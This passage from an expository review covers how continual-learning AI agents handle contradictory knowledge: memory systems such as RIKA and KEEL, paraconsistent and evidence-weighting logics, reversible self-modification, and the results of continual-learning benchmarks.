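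Here, one claim is "more specific" than another only if it implies the other. "Electronics prices are in cents" doesn't imply "all prices are in cents", so the first should not count as support for the second. A judge that treated every example of a rule as support would accept the false rule after three tasks about electronics.

### Results for RIKA and KEEL

Huang and Ma tested RIKA with four models on six series of tasks from CL-Bench, running each series five times. In the table, 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 1 is the maximum. The middle column gives the scores of agents that reread their past episodes in context.

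| Model | RIKA | Past episodes | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.232 | 0.183 | 0.140 (Mem0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.049 (Mem0) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.163 | 0.043 | 0.082 (ACE) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.084 (Mem0) |

RIKA had the best overall score with every model and scored highest in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task series. It did better than raw past episodes, which had usually beaten written lessons in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Lessons may therefore be worth writing down if a system checks them first, although the agents' context limit of 128,000 tokens may have lowered the scores for raw episodes. With GPT-5.4, the tests cost $25.89 with RIKA, $16.32 with past episodes and $62.35 with ACE.

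Memory still made results worse in some cases. Over a series of poker hands, Gemini-3-Flash won an average of 1.64 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand without memory, 0.95 with RIKA, and less than that with each of the other five methods.

The best evidence for waiting comes from changing only the admission rule.

| Admission rule | Harmful claims: database | Cohort studies | Codebases | Database score |
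|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIKA | 3.7% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.281 |
| Admit everything immediately | 22.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% | 0.225 |
| Defer everything | 5.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.265 |
| Choose at random | 14.2% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 0.249 |

Deferring every claim removed nearly as many harmful claims as RIKA did, but it also delayed useful facts. RIKA's rates are not far above the 2.5% expected by chance. The exact threshold for deferred claims mattered little, with database scores between 0.267 and 0.281 for thresholds from 2 to 5. When Huang and Ma had the system edit its old knowledge file instead of writing a new one, the database score fell to 0.249, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeated rewriting causes damage.

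KEEL (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, *Holding a Steady Course*, 2026), developed at Microsoft and the University of Illinois Chicago, reacts faster to counterevidence. It stores skills drawn from successes and lessons drawn from failures, and it tracks the status of each claim within a skill. A claim starts as "provisional", or as a "draft" if the evidence for it is incomplete. It becomes "confirmed" when the agent later uses it and passes the relevant tests. A single piece of direct counterevidence makes it "contradicted" if the model analysing the episode has at least medium confidence in that evidence. KEEL then hides the claim from the agent but keeps the record. A corrected version enters as a new claim and must be confirmed in the same way.

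Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.0% of the tasks without stored knowledge, 53.6% with the benchmark's own method for collecting skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. The average cost per task rose from $0.19 without stored knowledge to $0.80 with KEEL. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less, from 59.6% to 65.7%, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%.

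These results provide little evidence about whether tracking contradictions helps. KEEL tracks the status of claims in skills but not in lessons, and Opus 4.6 completed 63.9% of the tasks with lessons alone. Adding skills, and with them the status tracking, raised the total by three tasks out of 166, and each agent attempted each task only once. With skills alone, Opus 4.6 completed 59.0%, more than with the benchmark's method, but other differences between the two methods could explain the gap.

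### What these checks miss

A check can find conflicts only between claims that it represents and compares. NELL could not represent when a fact was true, so it could not tell a team's former coach from its current one. RIKA's judge compares claims two at a time, so it would miss a three-way conflict like the one about the reactor. It also compares a new claim only with stored claims that seem relevant, and a general rule may not seem relevant to the particular case that refutes it.

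The judge can make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when conflicts are rare. Suppose it compares each new claim with 1,000 old ones and wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs. It will raise about ten false alarms per new claim. If only one new claim in ten conflicts with an old one, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. An agent that acted on every alarm would mostly delete good claims. Comparing fewer pairs reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real conflict.

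Huang and Ma report no accuracy figure for their judge, so the scores are only indirect evidence that the judge works. RIKA also uses one model as agent, extractor and judge. Carlson and colleagues recommend components whose errors are unrelated, because two independent components that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time. A model that misreads a price when extracting a claim may well misread it again when judging the claim. Fan and colleagues suspect a similar problem in KEEL, where a weak model may draw the wrong conclusions about why an attempt failed.

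Counting evidence can also make a false claim hard to remove. Suppose the shop agent handles 20 tasks about electronics, and the extractor writes "all prices are in cents" after each one, bringing the claim's count to 20. RIKA's count has no upper limit and old evidence keeps its full weight, so the agent would need 18 contrary observations before the count fell below 3 and the rule was removed from the file. The repeated observations add almost no support for the claim, because they all come from the same product group.

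RIKA's main protection is to require each claim to state its scope, such as the version of the database it applies to. This seems to have worked in the database tasks, where the database's structure changes halfway through and RIKA kept its lead afterwards. KEEL avoids the false majority by letting one counterexample outweigh any number of successes, but this makes good claims easy to lose. If the analysis wrongly attributed a failure to a sound claim in 5% of the tasks that used it, the claim would have only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 tasks.

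A conflict can also stay in the agent's notes after RIKA has found it. Suppose the shop agent's rule about cents has a count of 20, and the agent then reads in a description of the book table that prices are in dollars. RIKA admits this fact immediately and records that it contradicts the rule, but it evaluates each claim by its own count, and both meet their thresholds. The knowledge file omits the record of the contradiction, so on its next task the agent reads that all prices are in cents and that book prices are in dollars, with no warning that one of these claims is false.

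## Acting on knowledge that still contains contradictions

RIKA can leave a false rule in an agent's notes beside the fact that refutes it. Any agent that can't run complete checks will have conflicts like this, and it still has to answer questions. Classical logic doesn't help, because it lets any conclusion follow from a contradiction.

### From one contradiction to anything

Suppose the shop agent's notes imply both that the novel's price is in cents and that it isn't. The agent can then prove that the novel is free:

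1. The novel's price is in cents, so either the novel's price is in cents or the novel is free.
2. The novel's price is not in cents.
3. Therefore the novel is free.

From p we can infer "p or q", and from "p or q" and "not p" we can infer q. The second step is called disjunctive syllogism, or reasoning by elimination. Because q can be any statement, the agent could also prove that the novel costs a million dollars or that the headphones are made of wood. Logicians call this explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century and finds no one in antiquity who accepted its conclusion.

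Explosion is a practical risk for programs that search for proofs. Many of them test a claim q by adding "not q" to the database and looking for a contradiction. If the database already contains a contradiction, the program can prove any q. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that databases commonly become inconsistent through typing errors or conflicting sources.

People and language models avoid this because they don't draw every conclusion that logic allows. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without losing energy, although the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that the electron must radiate. Physicists used the theory anyway, without drawing arbitrary conclusions about electrons. Similarly, a language model whose notes on units disagree would not conclude from them that the novel is free.

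The shop agent's wrong total of $20.24 came only from the rule about cents, not from the contradiction. Preventing explosion is therefore the easier half of the problem. An agent also has to limit the harm from whichever conflicting claim is false.

### Four values instead of two

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every statement. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap designed one for a computer that answers questions using several sources. The computer records separately whether any source has asserted a claim and whether any has denied it, so each claim has one of four values.

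| Claim | Asserted by | Denied by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headphones' price is in cents | Rule about cents, fact about electronics | – | Told true |
| The headphones cost $1,999 | – | Agent's assumption | Told false |
| The novel's price is in cents | Rule about cents | Fact about books | Both |
| The shop closes on Sundays | – | – | Neither |

"Not p" swaps told true and told false. "p or q" is told true if either part is, and told false if both parts are. Let p be "the novel's price is in cents", which has the value both, and let q be "the novel is free", which is only told false. Then "p or q" is told true because p is, and "not p" is told true because p is also told false. But q is not told true, so the third step of the proof fails.

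In exchange, the agent loses the method of elimination, even where its notes are consistent. If "if p then q" just means "not p or q", the agent also loses the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", which it needs to apply almost any rule. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, restore these steps as defaults. The agent may use elimination until a contradiction appears in the claim it relied on. It must then withdraw the result, even though the result may be true. Suppose the agent knew that the novel's price was in cents or dollars, ruled out cents because of the decimal point, and concluded that the price was in dollars. Once it applies the rule about cents to the novel, it has to withdraw "dollars".

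Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner on Belnap's plan with a language model as one of its sources. The reasoner prompts the model twice about each simple claim, once to verify it and once to refute it. In a demonstration, they supplied 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. They made some rules deliberately false, such as the rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further claims and found 92 conflicts with the answers of the language model, GPT-4o. The conflicting claims included that 25 opioids are not addictive and that 11 beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The remaining conclusions were still usable.

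These conflicts are between levels of abstraction, because a general rule about a class of drugs contradicts the model's information about particular ones. But the model evaluates only claims about individual drugs, so the reasoner marks 25 separate conclusions about opioids, and someone has to trace them back to the one bad rule. The planted errors were also easy for GPT-4o to detect. If a rule and the model shared a mistake, the reasoner would report agreement.

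Asking both questions also shows how often a model contradicts itself. Allen and colleagues tried this on two sets of factual questions with the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the proposed answers and could do neither for about 11%. Excluding these cases raised the models' score, which weights true and false answers equally, from 0.63 to 0.70 on one set and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the other, but the models then gave a verdict on fewer than 60% of the questions. In one comparison, GPT models produced the value "both" 59% of the time and Claude models about 20%, so it may depend on the model as much as on any real conflict in the evidence.

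Even when "both" is well founded, the agent can't decide what to do from that value alone. A user who asks what the headphones and the novel cost together wants one number. The agent could report that the total is $44.98 or $20.24, depending on the novel's unit, but it needs something besides the four values to choose between them.

### Keeping conflicting claims apart

Another way to contain a contradiction is to keep the two claims out of the same piece of reasoning. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form, divides its knowledge into microtheories. Each microtheory covers a subject or a point of view and is meant to be consistent, but two of them may contradict each other. A microtheory about Bram Stoker's novel can contain the claim that Dracula is a vampire, while one about the real world contains the claim that vampires do not exist.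 Cyc reasons within one microtheory and any more general ones that the microtheory inherits from, so it can use ordinary logic.

The shop agent could have one context for electronics, with prices in cents, and one for books, with prices in dollars. A question about both products needs information from each, and copying everything across would bring the contradiction back. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a method called "chunk and permeate", in which only selected conclusions pass from one context to another. It was designed for theories such as Leibniz's calculus, which treated an infinitely small quantity h as both non-zero and zero. To find the slope of x², one calculates

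((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h.

Dividing by h is allowed only if h is not zero, which holds in the first context. Only the result, 2x + h, passes into a second context, where h is zero and the slope is therefore 2x. The shop agent could do the same by converting each price to dollars in that price's own context and passing on only the amount. A third context would then add $19.99 and $24.99 to get $44.98.

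Philosophers have proposed that human belief is divided in a similar way. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. In his account, these beliefs belonged to different fragments, each consistent by itself, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

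Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such a mind with an access table, which lists the information available to someone under each condition. Their character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but he can't name the person in 23-H when asked. If we say simply that he believes she lives there, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. Models with the reversal curse have the same gap. An access table for the shop agent might look like this:

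| Question about | What the agent uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The headphones | Electronics prices are in cents | $19.99 |
| The novel | Book prices are in dollars | $24.99 |
| Both together | Divide by 100 before summing | $20.24 |

Only the last answer is wrong, because the agent used the wrong fragment for it. The main objection to separate contexts is that someone has to decide which one applies. In Cyc, people wrote the microtheories and the links between them. A learning agent has to make the decision itself, usually by searching its memory, and the search can return the wrong note. Access tables don't solve this, because Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open what mechanism connects a condition to its information.

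The agent also has to decide how finely to divide its knowledge. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to account for what a person does but coarse enough to form a pattern, since otherwise the table is only a list of separate dispositions. Similarly, an agent with a separate context for every product would have no contradictions between products, but nothing it learned about one product would help with the next.

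Fragments can also be useful. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that a creature with fast but fallible senses may need fragmented beliefs, presumably because a mistake made at a glance would otherwise affect everything else it believes. But they also argue, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, that rationality often requires trains of thought that make the fragments more unified.

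The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that fragments explain enough. A weak chess player may consider both the rules and the position of every piece and still choose the worse move. The player has all the relevant information within reach but fails to work out the consequences. An agent with both of its notes on units in its context can fail in the same way, in which case better retrieval wouldn't help.

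### Degrees of evidence

Belnap's computer treats one denial the same as a hundred. Pei Wang's NARS, or Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, counts them. It was built on his assumption that knowledge and resources are always insufficient, so it treats every claim as open to revision. Each claim has a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the claim. Frequency is the share of the evidence in favour, and confidence depends only on how much evidence there is. Confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no claim becomes permanent the way NELL's promoted beliefs did. Solving the second formula for the amount of evidence gives w = c / (1 − c).

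Suppose the shop agent has seen nine prices in cents, so it holds "prices in this database are in cents" with f = 1 and c = 0.9. It then receives the same claim with f = 0 and c = 0.5, based on a single price in dollars. The first has w = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the second has w = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. NARS revises by adding the evidence, which gives w = 10 and w⁺ = 9, so f = 0.9 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence rises even though the two claims conflict, because there is now more evidence. Classical logic would treat the two claims as a contradiction, but NARS combines them into one claim that is true of nine of the ten prices seen.

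NARS doesn't explode either. Its inference rules are a form of syllogism whose premises must share a term, so a conflict about prices implies nothing about opening hours. *Paraconsistent Logics* points out that Aristotle's syllogisms are paraconsistent too. But NARS can merge two claims only when it considers them together. According to Thórisson and colleagues, it saves time by lowering the priority of some knowledge, so a conflict with a low-priority claim could remain in memory for a long time.

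Revision also requires the two bodies of evidence to be independent. If the agent merged the first claim with a copy of itself, it would count nine observations as 18, and its confidence would rise from 0.9 to about 0.95. NARS therefore records the inputs behind each claim. If two claims share an input, it uses the one with the higher confidence instead of adding their evidence. An agent that writes its conclusions as ordinary text usually has no such record, so it can easily count its own earlier note as new evidence.

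Independent observations can still be unrepresentative. All nine prices in cents came from the electronics table, much like the repeated evidence that inflates a count in RIKA. In the database of Asawa and colleagues, two of the three product groups have prices in dollars, so a frequency of 0.9 is badly wrong for the database as a whole. To make decisions, NARS combines frequency f and confidence c into an expectation, c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, which is about 0.86 here. An agent that applied this to the next novel would be fairly sure that its price was in cents, when it is actually in dollars.

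### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Standard probability theory also uses degrees of belief, but it doesn't allow for undetected conflicts. If A implies B, A can't be more probable than B, even if nobody has noticed the implication. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is 7, every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

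Their alternative allows beliefs to be incoherent at any finite time but limits how far anyone could exploit them. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and traders can buy or sell shares at the reasoner's price. Suppose the reasoner gives 70% to "this program outputs 0" and 60% to "this program outputs 1", though the program outputs only one number. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, so they are guaranteed a profit of at least 30 cents.

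A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The reasoner can make a few mistakes like the one about the program, but not a lasting pattern of them, because an efficient trader could keep profiting from the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit of infinite time.

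This shows that reasoning well and being consistent at every moment are different goals. The paper calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical" as a design for a learner. It uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't decide what to think about, and may take an extremely long time to reach the promised behaviour. It also learns from a process that outputs only proven theorems, so the proofs don't cover the misread prices and facts that will go out of date in a continual learner's input.

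### Changes that can be undone

Bas Steunebrink's proposal concerns how a system changes rather than how it reasons. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), a set of slides from a safety workshop, he recommends that a system's changes to itself be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. He calls such systems experience-based AI, or EXPAI.

The shop agent could follow this approach when it first reads about the novel. It would add a small rule, "do not divide book prices by 100", and leave the old strategy in place. It would try the rule on some orders, record each result, and rely on the rule more as the results came in. If the rule failed, the agent could switch it off and return to the old strategy. This avoids the repeated rewriting that did so much damage in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It also differs from RIKA, which keeps a doubtful claim out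 of use until it has enough evidence.

The proposal responded to research on systems that would change themselves only after proving that the change was safe. The project abstract, reproduced in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), lists three objections to this approach. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a system from proving in general that whatever it can prove is true, so it can't fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. And finding a provably good change takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds that a system might perfectly optimise a mistaken goal.

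Testing by experience can miss faults. A rule that fails once in 100 uses has about a 61% chance of getting through its first 50 without a failure, so the agent would probably come to trust it. Ratings are also hard to assign when several tentative changes are active together, because ten changes can be on or off in 1,024 combinations and a fault may appear in only a few. Steunebrink proposes putting the system under pressure with many tests while it is still weak enough to control, which Kumar notes takes extensive hands-on teaching. AERA is Steunebrink's proof of concept, but the slides contain no measurements of how well reverting works.

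An agent can also undo only the changes it made to itself. If it has already charged a customer $20.24, restoring its old notes won't reverse the charge. Totals it saved while the bad rule was active will also remain unless it recorded where they came from.

### Tolerate, repair or wait

The main objection to these methods is that tolerating contradictions lets errors spread unnoticed. An agent that can work with a contradiction has less reason to look for it, and every conclusion it draws from the false side and stores becomes a new false claim. Allen and colleagues concede that if their language model gives a definite but wrong verdict, the error carries into later conclusions, as it would in any other reasoner. Only the verdicts "both" and "neither" signal a possible problem.

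Repairing a contradiction on thin evidence destroys true beliefs. Cherniak describes a person who believes that some of their own beliefs are false. If each of their other beliefs has a 99% chance of being true, deleting any one to restore consistency would remove a true belief 99 times out of 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a similar case, the "paradox of the preface", in which an author stands by every claim in a book but expects it to contain a mistake. It argues that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational, which AGM doesn't allow.

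Which side is right depends on what a wrong action would cost. Let P be the probability that the agent's preferred answer is correct, L the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and k the cost of finding out first. Acting immediately is better if

(1 − P) · L < k.

Suppose the shop agent assigns a probability of 0.86 to its rule about cents and is about to charge for the headphones and the novel. If the rule is wrong, the shop loses $24.74, so the expected loss is about $3.46. Another database query costs almost nothing, so the agent should run it. If the agent could only check by asking the owner, which would cost $5 in working time, it would do better to go ahead with this one order. But the same mistake would affect every similar order, so the expected loss over 100 of them is about $346, which a single $5 question would prevent. The expected loss from tolerating a contradiction therefore grows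 with how often the agent uses the claim.

Whether the action can be undone matters because it changes L. If the shop can correct a bill for 50 cents, the expected loss on one order falls to about 7 cents, and acting while watching for complaints is reasonable. That assumes someone reports the mistake, which an undercharged customer may not want to do. For a pharmacist's assistant, L can be a patient's life. If its notes contain both the claim that a beta-blocker is safe in asthma and the claim that it isn't, the assistant should recommend nothing until someone has checked. It can keep both claims in the meantime, since deleting the wrong one would leave only the false one.

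Repairs can also be reversible. An agent that hides a doubtful claim but keeps a copy, as KEEL does, loses little if the claim turns out to be true, so it can make repairs on weaker evidence than an agent that deletes claims permanently.

If a conflict goes undetected, the agent overestimates P. Before the shop agent read about the novel, all its evidence supported its rule, and it could have stayed just as confident after filing the new fact under books. So before an expensive or irreversible step, an agent has to check the claims that the step depends on against the raw data, even if nothing in its notes contradicts them.

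## What continual-learning benchmarks measure and find

How much checking an agent needs depends on how its reliability changes as it learns. Continual-learning benchmarks track whether a system's scores rise or fall from task to task. These scores are useful, but they can entirely miss conflicts between levels of abstraction.

### The classic scores

Suppose a network learns about the shop in three tasks: general rules about the database, then electronics, then books. Each task has 100 test questions. After each task, researchers test the network on everything it has learned so far.

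| After learning | Rules | Electronics | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 88% | – | – |
| Electronics | 93% | 90% | – |
| Books | 91% | 92% | 96% |

Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after learning task i, and let T be the number of tasks. The three standard scores are

average accuracy = (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j)

forgetting = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_{i<T} a(i, j) − a(T, j)]

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [a(T, j) − a(j, j)]

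Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 93%. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from their previous best. The network lost two points on rules and gained two on electronics, so its forgetting is zero. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since just after the network learned each one. Here it is +2.5 points, so later learning helped on average.

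All three scores look good, but the network could still contradict itself about most of the books. Suppose it correctly answers that the price is in dollars for 96 of the 100 books, but one of its nine wrong answers about rules is that all prices in the database are in cents. It then breaks 96 of the 100 constraints of the form "if all prices are in cents, this book's price is in cents", so τ is 0.96. The false rule lowers its average accuracy by only a third of a point. If it learned to answer all 100 questions about books correctly but kept the false rule, its average accuracy would rise and τ would reach 1.

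### Measuring gain instead of skill

Another weakness of these scores is that an agent built on a strong language model can do well without learning anything during the test. In Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), the source of the shop database, Asawa and colleagues address this with six tasks whose structure a model could not know from its training.

| Domain | Length | What an agent can discover | What earns reward |
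|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies |
| Software | 19 bug fixes | How two codebases are organised | Fixing bugs in few steps |
| Epidemiology | 20 datasets | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Predicting survival better than a simple average |
| Database | 40 questions | Units, column names and missing tables | Answering correctly with few queries |
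| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for each kind of product | Accurate forecasts |

Two or three experts reviewed each task. They judged whether the work was realistic, whether early discoveries would be useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve.

After question 20, the database gains the new column for electronics prices, one table gets the suffix "legacy" and loses some rows, and a date column splits into year and month and loses 30% of its old values. In the spectrum task, by contrast, the correct list of transmitters never changes, although different ones are active at different times. An agent that dropped every belief without recent support would cope well with the database change but do badly on the spectrum task, while an agent that never dropped a belief would have the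 opposite problem.

To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every instance. Gain is the difference in reward. Normalised gain divides this by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

On the database, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 of 40 possible points with experience and 8.20 without. Experience therefore gained it 13.85 of the 31.80 points still available, or 43.6%. Normalised reward uses the same formula but compares every system with one baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience.

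### Plain context against dedicated memory

The table gives averages over the six domains for nine of the twelve systems. "Plain context" means the agent keeps its full history in the prompt, and "notepad" means the model rewrites its own notes as it works.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
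| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |

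Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepad and ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but not for Mem0, which gained almost as much as plain context with the same model, although its reward was lower. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine points either way for plain context with GPT-5.4. They probably understate the uncertainty in gain, because each system ran five times with experience but only once without it.

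Results differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad made the best sales forecasts of any system. At poker, the same model won about 317 big blinds over 120 hands without notes, 115 with them, and 340 when it kept its full history in context instead.

Gain can also make a system with a poor baseline look better than it is. In epidemiology, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system but the lowest reward. Its notes helped a great deal, but its predictions were still worse than the simple average.

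### Clinging to old beliefs and overreacting to new evidence

To see where the gain comes from, Asawa and colleagues split it at the points where a task changes, such as the arrival of a new poker opponent. They call each stretch between changes a variant:

normalised gain = (f₁Δ₁ + f₂Δ₂) / (maximum − average without)

Here f₁ is the share of instances that start a new variant and Δ₁ is the average gain on them, while f₂ and Δ₂ are the same quantities for all other instances. The first term measures stability, because at the start of a variant the agent can use only older knowledge. The second measures plasticity, because on later instances the agent has already had some feedback on the new variant.

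The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system, while plain context and Claude Code were generally the most plastic. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability. The notepad's result fits the idea that written notes carry knowledge across changes, but the stability score is based on few instances. If each of the three stages of the spectrum task is a variant, only three of its 90 scans count towards stability, and the agent has no experience before the first of them.

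A low stability score also has two possible causes, which call for opposite remedies. The agent may have forgotten something useful, or it may have applied an old belief that no longer holds. Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback shows that their answers are wrong, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

They also describe the opposite fault, in which an agent lets one year's result override its long-run view of demand. The sales task rewards agents for finding stable growth rates. In one run, an agent received a score of 0.945, decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast sales rising from 321 to 580 over five years.

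Another agent failed to apply useful knowledge it had. It had already seen several epidemiological studies with different variables, but when a new dataset lacked some of those variables, it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to another study. It then gave the same survival estimates for all 28, and its reward was close to zero.

CL-Bench runs contain only 12 to 120 instances, and Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that update their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, some of which appear in a later benchmark that covers more kinds of work.

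### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes 120 "ladders" of five assignments each, written by more than 50 professionals and covering 89 job roles. In one ladder, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect it, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, tests the design's security, and finally writes notices for customers. Later assignments reuse earlier results. In the last one, the agent must also correct an existing draft wherever it conflicts with the agent's own measurements.

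An agent passes an assignment only if it meets every criterion, and assignments have about 27 criteria on average. If it fails, the ladder ends and all remaining assignments count as failed. The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. Models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

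Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of all assignments with one attempt at each. In a separate run, agents that failed an assignment received feedback on the kind of mistake they had made and could try once more. Opus 5 passed 47.7% in that run and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The feedback and extra attempt raised the score in 16 of the 17 combinations, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 points.

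The low share of completed ladders doesn't mean that agents got worse as they climbed. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with a second attempt allowed.

| Assignment | Ladders that reached it | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 24% of ladders, close to Opus 5's 23%. The later pass rates may also be high partly because agents reached the later assignments only on the easier ladders.

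The all-or-nothing rule also makes the scores sensitive to small grading errors. The grader, a language model, agreed with human judges on 96.9% of individual criteria. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of satisfied criteria at random, a perfect submission with 27 criteria would pass only about 43% of the time. The actual rate of wrong rejections must be lower, since Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, but it can't be calculated from the overall agreement rate.

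Above all, the results don't show how much the agents learned. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring this would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each ladder, but the researchers did not run one. The choice of harness clearly affects scores. When allowed a second attempt, six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another, but the harnesses may differ in much more than how they store experience.

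### Learning with fixed weights

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a smaller study, includes the missing control. It gave agents 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, taken from the τ-bench benchmark. An agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. Each agent worked through all the tasks four times, and in two conditions it wrote a lesson to memory after each conversation. In one of these conditions the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while in the other it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

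| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Shown the correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | – | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first pass and 23 on its fourth. Without memory, its results stayed roughly the same, so the improvement must have come from the stored lessons.

But the lessons may not apply beyond the tasks they came from. By late in the first pass, agents with memory had lessons from most of the earlier tasks, yet over that pass they succeeded about as often as agents without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to how little the benchmark's tasks have in common. They argue that the agents weren't simply storing answers, since each lesson is a rule about when to do something, and each model also did better when it read lessons the other had written. But both models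 faced the same 97 tasks, so this result shows that another model can understand the lessons, not that they help with new problems.

The study also shows that a score designed for fixed systems can miss learning. The usual reliability measure on τ-bench counts a task only if the agent solves it on every attempt. An agent that fails a task, learns from a correction and then solves it three times in a row gets no credit for that task. With four attempts per task, Mistral Large scored 3.1% on this measure in all three conditions.

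Tablan and colleagues therefore add the hold rate, the chance that an agent solves a task again on the next pass after solving it once. For Mistral Large, the hold rate was 88% when the agent learned only from success or failure. With corrections, the agent solved more tasks, but its hold rate was 65%.

These conditions are favourable for memory because the feedback was always right and the bank's policies never changed. Under the memory instructions, an agent may not contradict or weaken a rule it has recorded as verified, with a narrow exception for merging similar rules. If an observation conflicts with such a rule, the agent has to save the conflict as a separate note, so after a policy change the memory would contain both the old rule and the evidence against it. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

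### Agents that rewrite their own procedures

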